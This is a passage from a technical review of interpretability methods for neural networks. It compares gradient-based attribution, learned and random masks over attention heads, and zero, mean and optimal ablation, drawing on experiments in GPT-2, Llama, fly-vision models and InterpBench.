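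If redundancy caused the poor rankings, runs with more joint damage should have lower rank correlations. In Ye's figures for the ten sorting runs, joint damage and rank correlation have a correlation of −0.44, which is in the predicted direction but could easily be chance. The labels also depend on the ranks, so a run with a poor rank correlation tends to have more Bloats to remove.

Ablating the sorting network's top components one at a time would have been misleading, as with the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. A researcher who checked a screen this way would have rejected many Bloats as false positives, although ablating the Bloats as a group makes the network sort much worse. Methods that use masks to search for joint effects are meant to avoid this error.

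### Gradient size by layer

On sorting, the errors varied with depth. With layers numbered from 0, layer 1 had 21 of the 35 overrated heads. Layer 3 had none of these, but it had 17 of the 31 underrated heads. The average gradient norms of the heads in the four layers were 0.139, 0.172, 0.093 and 0.052, so the average head in layer 1 scored 3.3 times as high as the average head in layer 3.

Ye also reports that particular heads kept the same role across runs, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the pattern by layer. Head 3 in layer 3 was underrated in seven of ten runs, and two heads in layer 1 were overrated in six. The heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so no head number should be favoured over another. Spreading 17 cases evenly over four heads gives 4.25 each, and 21 cases give 5.25, so counts of seven and six are about what chance would produce.

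Gradient norms also fell with depth on the reversing task, where the ranking was fairly accurate, so larger gradients in early layers do not by themselves distort the ranking. They distort it when the later layers matter more, which seems to be the case on the sorting task.

In pretrained language models, early layers usually matter more than later ones. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, bypassed one layer at a time and measured the increase in loss. In the transformers they tested, bypassing early layers increased the loss most, and layer 0 often had the largest effect. They also calculated the average squared norm of the gradient with respect to each layer's weights, which is close to the square of Ye's score, and found that it correlated with the increase in loss from bypassing the layer. A score that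 favours early layers would therefore rank such a model's layers in roughly the right order.

Ye expected the mismatch to be worse in larger, more natural models. The results for whole layers are evidence against that, but they don't show whether gradients correctly rank the heads within a layer. Abbes and colleagues treat their gradient measurements only as supporting evidence, because the size of a weight gradient depends on the scale of the weights.

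### Every connection in a model of fly vision

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) provides a better test of attribution patching. It studies flyvis, a network that models the visual system of the fruit fly. The network's wiring follows a map of the fly's brain, and its developers trained the remaining parameters to estimate motion in videos. It has about 45,000 neurons and 1.5 million connections. All the connections from one cell type to another share a single trained strength, so there are only 604 strengths to remove. Below, "connection" refers to one of these shared strengths.

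Dhawan tested two behaviours in each of ten trained versions of the model, giving 20 model–behaviour pairs. In one behaviour, the model reports the direction of a moving striped pattern. In the other, the stripes swap light and dark at every step, and the model reports the opposite direction. Removing each connection separately took 12,080 interventions for each kind of replacement value, and Dhawan ran each of them three times.

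Dhawan replaced a connection's current with zero, with its average on patterns moving in other directions (mean replacement), or with its current during the other behaviour. Dhawan adapted two gradient scores to each kind of replacement: attribution patching for connections, and integrated gradients with 20 steps. The table compares the scores with the true effects of mean replacement, averaged over the 20 pairs.

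| Score | Intervention it was built to estimate | Rank correlation over all 604 connections | AUROC for the true top 20 | Share of the true top 20 in the score's top 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | mean replacement | 0.87 | 0.970 | 66% |
| Attribution patching | zero ablation | 0.13 | 0.933 | 49% |
| Integrated gradients | mean replacement | 0.48 | 0.947 | 51% |
| Integrated gradients | zero ablation | 0.06 | 0.918 | 44% |

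AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true top 20 scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the other 584. It stayed above 0.91 for every combination of score and replacement, so even a mismatched score ranked most of the important connections fairly high. The rest of the ranking was almost unrelated to the true effects. Dhawan concludes that the scores can identify important connections under any of these baselines, but their sizes are meaningful only for the intervention whose effect they were built to estimate.

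The likely reason for the drop from 0.87 to 0.13 is that a connection with a strong, steady current matters far more under zero ablation than under mean replacement, as does a head with a large but steady output. Measurement noise can't explain the drop, because the three repetitions always produced the same top 20 connections by effect size, and their full rankings had correlations of at least 0.98. The drop was nearly as large, from 0.78 to 0.13, when Dhawan compared only the 100 connections with the largest true effects.

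The high AUROC values also look less impressive when the scores are used to screen for important connections. At 0.933, a typical connection from the true top 20 has about 39 less important ones ranked above it. At 0.970, it still has about 18. Across the 20 pairs, attribution patching left 72 of the 400 true top-20 connections (18%) out of its own top 40, even when it matched the intervention. Integrated gradients left out 127 (32%). Both scores still did better than Dhawan had predicted. Before the analysis, Dhawan recorded a prediction that AUROC on the second behaviour would be at most 0.75 in six or more of the ten models, but the average was 0.94 to 0.95.

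Integrated gradients did worse than a single gradient, most likely because Dhawan's version changes all 604 connections together along the path, whereas the experiment removes one connection at a time. Zhang and Wang used a separate path for each head and got the opposite result.

The choice of intervention also affects how well gradient methods do in language models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that methods that did well when components took their values from another prompt did much worse when those components were set to zero.

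#### How many top connections are enough

Dhawan also tested whether the top-ranked connections could produce the behaviour alone, by keeping the top $k$, setting the rest to zero, and checking whether the network still matched the full model on at least six of eight clips. When connections were ranked by their exact individual effects, a match took a median of 320 connections, more than half the network. When they were ranked by attribution patching, the median was all 604. So even a perfect ranking of individual effects doesn't identify a small set that can do the task, although setting hundreds of connections to zero may also push the remaining ones outside their normal range.

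A milder replacement made the sets look much smaller than they were. Dhawan replaced the removed connections with their average currents on the same clip and searched for the best set directly. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, finding sets with a median size of 4.5 connections. But only three of those 16 sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the network's output. The average currents must have carried information about the motion in the clip, so the connections they replaced still contributed to the output. Dhawan therefore took the averages for the main experiments from other clips, much as Wang, Variengien and colleagues averaged over sentences without a repeated name.

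### Networks with a planted circuit

Exhaustive ablation measures what each component contributes, but it doesn't reveal the algorithm the network uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network to carry out an algorithm they chose. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made 86 small transformers this way. They started from simple programs, such as one that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", and assigned each step to particular heads or MLP blocks.

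The training procedure replaced an assigned component's activation with its value on another input, and penalised the network if its output didn't change as the program's would. It did the same with unassigned components, but penalised any change in the output. This produces a network with a known list of the connections that belong to the circuit, which other methods' results can be checked against.

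Gupta and colleagues compared several methods on 16 of these networks, using AUROC to measure how well each method separated the circuit's connections from the others. ACDC, which tests connections by direct intervention, did far better than attribution patching for connections. A randomly chosen AUROC value from ACDC's results would be higher than one from attribution patching's about 91% of the time. Against attribution patching with integrated gradients, the figure was only 56%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.10$). Gupta and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients were as good as direct intervention on these tasks, but 16 networks are too few to establish that.

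They suggest that attribution patching did poorly because the gradients in these networks were very small, perhaps as a result of training to near-perfect accuracy. Small gradients alone wouldn't change a ranking, since dividing every score by 1,000 leaves the order the same. The more likely problem is that saturation affects some connections more than others, and integrated gradients can correct for this. This may also be why integrated gradients helped here but not in the fly model, which outputs a continuous estimate of motion rather than a confident choice between labels.

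Whether the answer key is right about which components matter depends on the intervention. Swapping or mean-ablating a single unassigned component changed almost none of the outputs. Setting one to zero changed outputs in several networks, and in one network it could change every output. Mean-ablating all the unassigned components together also lowered accuracy in most networks, to as little as 63% on the classification tasks. Gupta and colleagues think such a large intervention pushes activations outside their normal range, but the result would be the same if unassigned components could compensate for each other.

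*InterpBench* trained its 69 later networks by intervening on about half of the unassigned components at once, to discourage such backups. This should make the answer key more reliable, but it also removes some of the redundancy that made Ye's single ablations misleading. A method that does well on these networks could therefore still fail on a language model whose heads replace one another. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, uses InterpBench as its test with known answers.

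## Masks over many components at once

Testing one component at a time can miss redundant components, as it did in Ye's sorting networks. A language model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads and about 9.3 trillion sets of five, which is too many groups to test them all. Researchers instead use a mask with a switch for each component. They either train the switches, or set them at random many times and work out from the results which components matter.

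### Training the gates

A learned mask puts a gate $\xi_i$ on each component's output, where 1 leaves the output unchanged and 0 removes it. The gate gradient described earlier is the slope of the metric when every gate equals 1. Training a mask means following that slope for many steps and recomputing it after each one, so every gate's gradient reflects the current state of the others. The aim is to minimise

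$$\text{task loss}(\xi) + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of gates that are not } 0).$$

The sparsity weight $\lambda$ is the penalty for keeping one component. In the earlier examples, the redundant pair outputs $\min(1, a+b)$, and the pair in which both components are needed outputs $ab$. Here $a=b=1$, and the task loss is 1 minus the output.

| Open gates | Objective, redundant pair | Objective, both needed |
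| --- | --- | --- |
| both | $2\lambda$ | $2\lambda$ |
| one | $\lambda$ | $1+\lambda$ |
| none | 1 | 1 |

For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the best mask for the redundant pair keeps exactly one component. Single ablations give both components a score of zero, so pruning by those scores would delete both and lose the output. When both components are needed, the best mask keeps both if $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and neither if it is above 0.5. The number of components kept therefore depends on $\lambda$ as well as on the model, so it makes sense to train masks at several values of $\lambda$.

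Gradient descent can't minimise this objective directly, because the number of open gates changes in jumps. Penalising the sum of the gates would be smooth, but it would reward turning components down rather than off. The usual solution is the hard-concrete distribution, which makes each gate random during training. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, use this version:

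$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \theta\Big)\right), \qquad \xi = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big).$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\theta$ is the parameter that training adjusts, and $\beta$ is a constant. The value $s$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Stretching its range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then clipping the result to between 0 and 1, means the gate can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. With $\beta = 1$ and $\theta = 0$, each of these two outcomes has a probability of 1/12. Raising $\theta$ to 4 makes the gate equal 1 in 83% of samples and almost never 0.

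The objective then uses the expected number of open gates, $\sum_i \sigma(\theta_i + \beta \log 11)$, in place of the count, and this sum is differentiable everywhere. The task loss also gives $\theta$ a gradient whenever the gate is strictly between 0 and 1. After training, researchers round each gate to 0 or 1.

### Early masks

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, put such gates on the 48 heads in the encoder, the half of an English–Russian translation model that reads the source sentence. They could close 38 of the gates and lose only 0.15 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with reference translations. On film subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. Heads with recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's subject, were the last to be removed.

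However, the encoder kept training while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over work from the others. Heads that had attended to neighbouring words, for example, began to track grammatical relations too. The result therefore shows how few heads a translation model needs after adjusting, which may be fewer than the original model used.

Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing BERT's weights and training only a mask over its neurons and a small classifier on top. As a control, they trained the same kind of mask on a BERT whose layers they had reset to random weights.

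| Task | Score, trained BERT | Score, layers reset | Score, layers and word embeddings reset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Grammatical parsing | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Recognising names | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |

A masked network can thus tag parts of speech fairly well even if its layers have learned nothing. Most of this accuracy probably comes from the word embeddings, since many words nearly always have the same part of speech, and a small classifier without any mask scored 86.53 on the same reset model. A high score after masking is therefore weak evidence that the trained layers do the task. For parsing, the gap of over 30 points is much better evidence. Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025).

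In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) looked for the fewest units whose values they could change to flip a model's answer. Their model was an LSTM, an older kind of language model, with 1,300 units. They trained both a mask that selected which units to overwrite and the new values for those units. They set a limit on the number of units and adjusted $\lambda$ to enforce it, rather than keeping $\lambda$ fixed. They also added a penalty for changing the model's other predictions.

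Overwriting five units at the subject of a sentence changed the model's preference between a singular and a plural verb in 88.8% of cases. In a separate comparison, training with hard-concrete gates took half an hour and found 4.3 units on average. A method that samples true on-off masks took 3.6 hours, found six units and had lower accuracy.

Learned replacement values can make units look more important than they are in normal use. Two of the units that De Cao and colleagues found had a learned value of −1.00 for one of the two verb forms, which is the lower limit of an LSTM unit's output. Setting the units to such extreme values shows that they can control the verb, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally uses them to do so.

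### Causal Head Gating

A surviving gate is ambiguous if the penalty is weak, because a gate may stay open simply because closing it makes no difference. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, address this by training the mask under pressure in both directions. They first fit gates between 0 and 1 with no penalty. From that starting point they train once with a small reward for open gates, which gives $G^+$, and once with a small reward for closed gates, which gives $G^-$. The classes follow from comparing the two:

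| Class of head | Gate in $G^+$ | Gate in $G^-$ | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facilitating | open | open | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | closed | closed | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | open | closed | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ |

The task loss is the standard next-token loss, so the method does not require prompt pairs and can be used on long answers, such as step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. It has one parameter per head, and fitting takes minutes. Nam and colleagues applied it to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a head as facilitating if its score was at least 0.5. About 26% of heads were facilitating for syntax, 27% for common-sense questions and 53% for mathematics.

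They checked the classes by opening and closing individual gates in the $G^+$ mask. Closing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the right answer, closing interfering heads raised it, and closing irrelevant heads did very little. This confirms that the training worked, but they ran the test with the rest of the trained mask in place, so a head could have a different effect in the intact model.

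The set of heads in each class also changed a lot between runs. For each class, the table gives the percentage of heads in Llama 3.1 8B that fell into it in all ten runs and the percentage that did so in at least one.

| Task | Facilitating, all runs | Facilitating, any run | Interfering, all runs | Interfering, any run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax | 1.4 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| Common sense | 18.7 | 60.3 | 0.6 | 22.2 |
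| Mathematics | 25.3 | 75.0 | 1.0 | 21.2 |

For syntax, the "any run" figures add to 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of the heads must have been in both classes, presumably in different runs. Redundancy explains some of the instability. With the redundant pair from before, $G^+$ keeps both components and $G^-$ keeps one, so one looks facilitating and the other irrelevant. Which one is which depends on chance. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Incomplete training could also produce some of this variation, and they don't separate its effect from that of redundancy.

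They also report correlations averaging 99.2% between the head scores of different models. Because the models have different numbers of heads, these correlations must compare the overall distributions of scores, so they can't show that corresponding heads perform the same function.

Activation patching partly supports the scores. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, heads identified by patching scored significantly higher for facilitation than the other heads. The comparison used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 runs, which is a lenient test when most heads are facilitating in at least one run.

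A variant trains one mask to keep a skill and remove a closely related one. Nam and colleagues tried to remove the ability to follow a written instruction while keeping the ability to infer a task from examples, and the reverse. They trained on five simple word tasks and tested on a sixth. When they removed instruction-following, accuracy on forming plurals fell from 98% to 0% with instructions but only to 92% with examples. Removing the ability to infer the task from examples separated the two skills poorly on plurals, because accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) later applied the three classes to overconfident errors.

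### Random masks and regression

Random masks need no gradients at all. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* describes a search that zeroes a random 1–5% of the heads, measures accuracy on the task, repeats this a few hundred times at most, and estimates each head's effect by regression. Kramár and colleagues' random-subset check for missed components relies on the same idea. The regression model is

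$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is the accuracy under mask $i$, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if that mask zeroes head $j$, $x_j$ is the head's effect and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything the model leaves out. For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used 100 masks for 1,024 heads, so there are ten times as many unknowns as measurements and many solutions fit. They pick one with the Lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute effects and so sets most of them to exactly zero. If only $k$ of $N$ heads matter and their effects add up, theory suggests that the number of masks needs to grow only as $k \log(N/k)$.

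Zeroing the five heads that the search identified lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by 40.6 ± 6.8 points from a baseline of 78.5%. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by 5.99 ± 5.82 points. On four general benchmarks, zeroing the selected heads lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point on average. It also lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points, so their effect isn't specific to the word problems. Replacing the heads' outputs with their means instead of zeros lowered GSM8K accuracy by a similar amount, 36.3 points.

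Two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, account for 35 points. An earlier study of arithmetic found the same two heads and reported that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

The results show little damage on unrelated tasks partly because the researchers first filtered out "universal" heads. Removing one of these, L1H29, lowers accuracy by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general benchmarks.

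The table compares the search with two slower methods on Llama 3.1 8B. "Single ranking" ablates each head once and selects the five whose removal lowers performance most. "Step by step" removes the head whose loss lowers performance most, tests all the remaining heads again, and repeats until it has removed five. The figures are the drops in performance after zeroing the five heads.

| Task | Step by step (5,120 evaluations) | Single ranking (1,024) | Random masks (100 or 200) | Random masks, average of three runs |
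| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 40.6 |
| Writing code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 | 80.0 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 | 18.3 |

The step-by-step search did better than the single ranking on all four tasks, and by 27.6 points on swearing. The difference shows how much worse the results can be when a researcher ranks heads individually and then removes them together. The figures in the third column come from the study's comparison of methods, and each is better than the three-run average the study reports elsewhere. On average, random masks did worse than the single ranking on every task except swearing.

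Searching for good settings also reduces the compute the method saves. The recommended procedure tries 100, 200 and 300 masks at each of three densities and keeps the best setting. If run separately, these nine combinations take 1,800 evaluations, more than ablating every head once. The method therefore saves compute only if good settings carry over from one task or model to another.

#### What 100 masks can measure

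At a density of 2%, each mask zeroes about 20 heads, and each head is off in only about two of the 100 masks. If each head's two masks are random, there is a 19% chance that some other head is off in exactly the same two masks as a given important head, and no regression can tell those heads apart. The measurements are also noisy, because zeroing the other 19 or so heads in the mask lowers the score too. Zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points, so zeroing 20 might lower it by four times as much.

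This may explain why the search often missed heads that single ablation ranks highly. With 100 masks it found a third of the top five on average, and with 300 just over half. The researchers attribute the misses to the small effects of the lower-ranked heads, but the search also found only half of the top two, which have large effects.

Universal heads also hide the effects of other heads in the same mask. Ablating either of two such heads lowers GSM8K accuracy by about 77 points, so any mask that includes one brings accuracy close to zero, regardless of which other heads it includes.

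Although the masks switch off many heads at once, they hardly test joint effects. At 2% density, a given pair of heads is off together in one mask out of 2,500, so 100 masks have about a 4% chance of including the pair. If they don't include it and the two heads are redundant, the regression gives both a coefficient near zero, because switching off either one alone has no effect. Denser masks would include more pairs, but they would break the model. Another method, ProxySPEX, estimates interactions. In the study's comparison, it searched 96 heads with 500 evaluations, and switching off the five heads it chose lowered GSM8K accuracy by 41.9 points. The drop was 41.1 points for random masks, which used 300 evaluations to search all 1,024 heads. The comparison gave ProxySPEX a tenth of the evaluations its developers had used.

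Causal Head Gating found that about half of all heads help with mathematics, which also casts doubt on the assumption that few heads matter. The two results are compatible if a few heads have large effects and many have small effects that the Lasso sets to zero. The compressed-sensing researchers report that the model does poorly when only the selected heads remain, and they call those heads necessary but not sufficient.

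### Searching by halves

A search can use each result to choose the next mask, rather than fixing all the masks in advance. Laboratories do this when they pool blood samples and retest only the pools that come back positive. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) applies this approach to language models in a method called MechaRule. The method ablates a group of units and measures the share of answers that change from right to wrong. If even a cautious upper estimate of this share is below a threshold, it discards the whole group. Otherwise it splits the group in half and tests each half. If only one of 1,024 units is important, finding it takes at most 21 tests.

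The units are the individual entries of the vector that an MLP block adds to the stream, so they aren't neurons as defined here. The search was compared with exhaustive ablation on arithmetic and on prompts that get around a model's safety training. It found 97.0% of the units with the largest effects, using 2.14% of the computation.

MechaRule assumes that a strong unit's effect still shows when weaker units are ablated too, which Sovrano and colleagues call overtopping. It doesn't assume that effects add up. If another unit in the group cancels the effect, the search discards both. The search can also miss two redundant units, because ablating them together changes the answers, but if the split separates them, neither half has an effect. If ablating a group has an effect but ablating either half alone doesn't, the group must contain components that can replace each other.

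MechaRule also uses a gradient score to shorten the list of candidates before the search begins. Important units that this score misses never enter a group, so the search can't find them.

### Different masks with the same score

For the redundant pair, two masks are equally good and the same size, so looking for the smallest mask doesn't decide between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves this for a similar network, in which two nodes copy the input and the output is on if either node is on. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that in small networks where researchers could enumerate every candidate, several sets of components reproduced the network's behaviour with no error.

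Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for such alternatives in GPT-2. They trained masks over the connections between components and set every excluded connection to zero. They then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. On IOI, the first mask kept 1,158 connections and the second 1,289, out of about 32,500. The two masks shared only 96, yet with either one the model preferred the right name on every prompt. The same search found a mask with just three connections. None of the three was essential, since good masks still existed after the researchers excluded any one of them.

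Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist in the normal model, but one of their measurements makes this doubtful. When they removed the first mask's connections and kept all the others, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the same as guessing between two names. The remaining connections included 93% of the second mask. Either the second mask depends on the few connections it shares with the first, or it works only when nearly all other connections are removed. In the second case, training has found a subnetwork that can do the task but that the intact model may not use. The training objective makes this more likely because it rewards masks whose removal breaks the task.

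The alternative sets that Makou and colleagues extracted for the copying task were interchangeable, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternatives were not. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) adds that a model's uncertain answers tend to have more such alternatives than its confident ones. Restricting a screen to confident answers may therefore give more stable masks.

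Researchers can distinguish some masks by comparing them with the full model under further interventions. In the two-node example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, suppose the input is off and a researcher forces the first node on. The full network's output turns on, but a mask that keeps only the second node leaves it off. Forcing the second node on rules out the other one-node mask in the same way, so only the mask that keeps both nodes matches the full network. A simpler precaution is to train the mask many times and report how often each component survives. De Cao and colleagues trained the mask 25 times for verb number. Three units appeared in every run, and three others appeared in 32%, 44% and 56% of runs. Earlier researchers had identified the 44% unit by ablating units one at a time, but a single run of mask training would probably have missed it.

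## What ablation itself can get wrong

Ablation can be wrong, although researchers usually treat its result as the true answer because the gradient score before it is only an estimate. An ablation can remove the wrong thing, rely on a metric that is already too low to fall further, or insert a replacement value that itself does damage. Other components can also compensate for the missing one, which can make a component that the model uses look unused.

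### Zeroing the wrong numbers

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang describes a mistake in existing code for ablating heads. Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the resulting 768 numbers to the stream. Removing one head means setting its 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication. The faulty code instead zeroed 64 entries of the result, where every entry already mixed contributions from all 12 heads.

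Suppose a layer has two heads that produce one number each, $z_1 = 3$ and $z_2 = 1$, and the output matrix turns them into $(z_1 + z_2,\ z_1 - z_2) = (4, 2)$. Removing the first head gives $(1, -1)$. Zeroing the first entry of the output instead gives $(0, 2)$, which removes both heads' contributions to that entry but leaves the first head's contribution to the second entry.

Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. Each prompt has four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model should continue with the fourth. A head's effect is the fall in the log-probability of that word when the head is ablated. Across all 144 heads, the effects under the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. Two random lists of five would also share none 84% of the time, so the faulty code's list was about as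 informative as a random one. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no overlap.

The mistake is easy to miss because the faulty code still changes the model's output and produces a ranking. Huang's tests therefore check the numbers that enter the output matrix. The ablation must set the chosen head's 64 numbers to zero, leave the others unchanged, and have no effect once the researcher switches it off. The gates that Lu and colleagues describe for their multimodal models also act after the output matrix, so they would fail the same tests.

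### Metrics with no room to fall

Huang used addition ("Q: 7+5=") as a control task, and GPT-2 small got none of 200 problems right. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so by this metric every head looks irrelevant to addition. Accuracy can also miss an ablation's effect on copying. The model got 99.5% of those prompts right, and an ablation could make it much less confident on every prompt without changing any answers.

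Log-probability can change in both cases. It averaged −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on addition, which correspond to typical probabilities of 44% and 0.06% for the right answer. But GPT-2 small still can't add, so addition is a weak control for it even with log-probability. If an ablation lowers the log-probability of the right sum from −7.4 to −7.7, it has changed the probability of an answer the model wasn't going to give, perhaps by making the model less likely to output any number.

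### Real effects that aren't specific

Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts and measured them again on 100 new ones. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Two controls show how large an effect to expect from other heads. One draws five heads at random from the whole model, and the other draws five unselected heads from the same layers as the selected ones.

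| Heads | Average fall in log-probability on new copying prompts | Middle 90% of 1,000 draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The selected five | 0.412 | – |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random, same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No draw of either kind matched the selected heads, which gives $p = 0.001$, the lowest value that 1,000 draws allow. The control by layer is more important because three of the five heads are in layer 0, and early layers may matter more for any text. Both controls reuse the 144 effects Huang had already measured, so they need no further forward passes, and the whole experiment took about three minutes on a laptop. However, the figures are averages of single-head effects, and Huang never ablated the five heads together, so the experiment can't reveal redundancy between them.

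To test whether the heads are specific to copying, Huang subtracted the effect of ablating them on addition from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, which implies that ablating the heads lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27, two-thirds of the drop on copying. About 8% of random draws had a difference at least as large ($p = 0.078$). Huang then ran one larger test with 500 prompts per task, having decided in advance to report it whatever the result. The difference shrank to 0.056, and $p$ rose to 0.274.

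The five heads therefore matter much more for copying in GPT-2 small than other heads do, but they may matter about as much for text in general as they do for copying. Earlier work by Elhage and colleagues also suggests that their role is limited. This kind of copying takes two heads, with the later one using the earlier one's output, so a head in layer 0 could do only the first step. In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the selected heads did pass the specificity test (a difference of 0.492, $p = 0.001$).

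Huang set heads to zero throughout and lists this as a limitation, because the model never met such values in training.

### What goes in the component's place

Suppose a component outputs 12 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 10 when it is singular, and the two cases are equally common. The next layer has learned to subtract 11, which leaves +1 for plural and −1 for singular. The table shows how ablating the component affects this result.

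| Replacement | Result after subtracting 11 | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | −11 on every prompt | 122 |
| Mean (11) | 0 on every prompt | 1 |
| Value from a random prompt | +1 or −1, wrong half the time | 2 |

Zero ablation gives the later layers a "singular" signal 11 times as strong as any they have received before, rather than leaving them without information about the subject. Most of the damage then comes from removing the constant part of the output, which carries no information about the sentence.

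Mean ablation can also mislead because it may replace a component's output with a value the component never produces. If the output is −1 or +1 equally often, and the next layer uses only its magnitude, replacing it with the mean of 0 disrupts the computation on every prompt even though the sign never mattered. The mean also keeps whatever the outputs on the reference prompts have in common. If "Mary" is the right answer to every reference prompt, the average output of a Name Mover Head still promotes "Mary", and mean ablation will make the head look useless.

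*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) plotted the values of single entries in the heads' outputs, before the output matrix is applied. Most were centred on zero, but a minority were not. One entry in RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, had two peaks, neither at zero. The paper proposed ablating each entry by replacing it with its most common value. It compared this with other replacements by ablating a random half of the entries in four models. The table gives accuracy in per cent at predicting the next token (OPT and Mistral), a hidden token (RoBERTa) or the label of an image (ViT).

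| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (intact model) | 55.05 | 60.05 | 73.04 | 80.32 |
| Most common value | 44.54 | 51.30 | 52.55 | 47.72 |
| Mean | 42.39 | 49.71 | 51.10 | 48.65 |
| Zero | 41.77 | 48.03 | 48.69 | 48.65 |
| Value from random tokens or pixels | 27.51 | 26.10 | 24.83 | 39.29 |

The first three replacements do similar damage, which is expected if most entries are centred on zero. Resampling does far more damage, but its replacement values came from meaningless inputs. The later layers receive conflicting information when half the entries come from such an input and half from the real text. A well-matched prompt pair avoids most of this conflict.

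### Looking for the least harmful constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which an ablation lowers performance. Deletion removes information that the component supplied about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts it in a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion is evidence that the component matters, so they look for the constant that does the least damage:

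$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big).$$

$M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on prompt $x$, $M(x; a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss between the two predictions. There is no formula for $a^*$, so it is estimated by gradient descent starting from the mean.

No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can do better than the best one. Resampling picks a constant at random each time, so its average damage is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best one. In the example where only the size of the output matters, the best constant is +1 or −1, and the damage is zero.

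Li and Janson compared the methods on IOI, using the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. As a reference, they patched in each component's value from the same sentence with random names. The middle column shows the damage from ablating with the best constant as a share of the damage from each method, for the median component.

| Replacement | Damage that remains with the best constant | Rank correlation with the reference |
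| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from another IOI prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Same sentence, random names | 88.9% | 1 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Zero-ablating the median component does about nine times as much damage as necessary, and mean-ablating it does three times the necessary damage. By Li and Janson's argument, all of the excess is spoofing. Zero ablation and the patch also rank the components quite differently. A researcher who checks attribution patching scores with zero ablation may therefore blame the gradient for a disagreement that comes from the ablation.

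Here zero ablation was worse than resampling, the reverse of what Pochinkov and colleagues found. This is probably because Li and Janson took their replacement values from other IOI sentences instead of random tokens, and ablated one component at a time. Their components also included whole MLP blocks, whose outputs may be far from zero.

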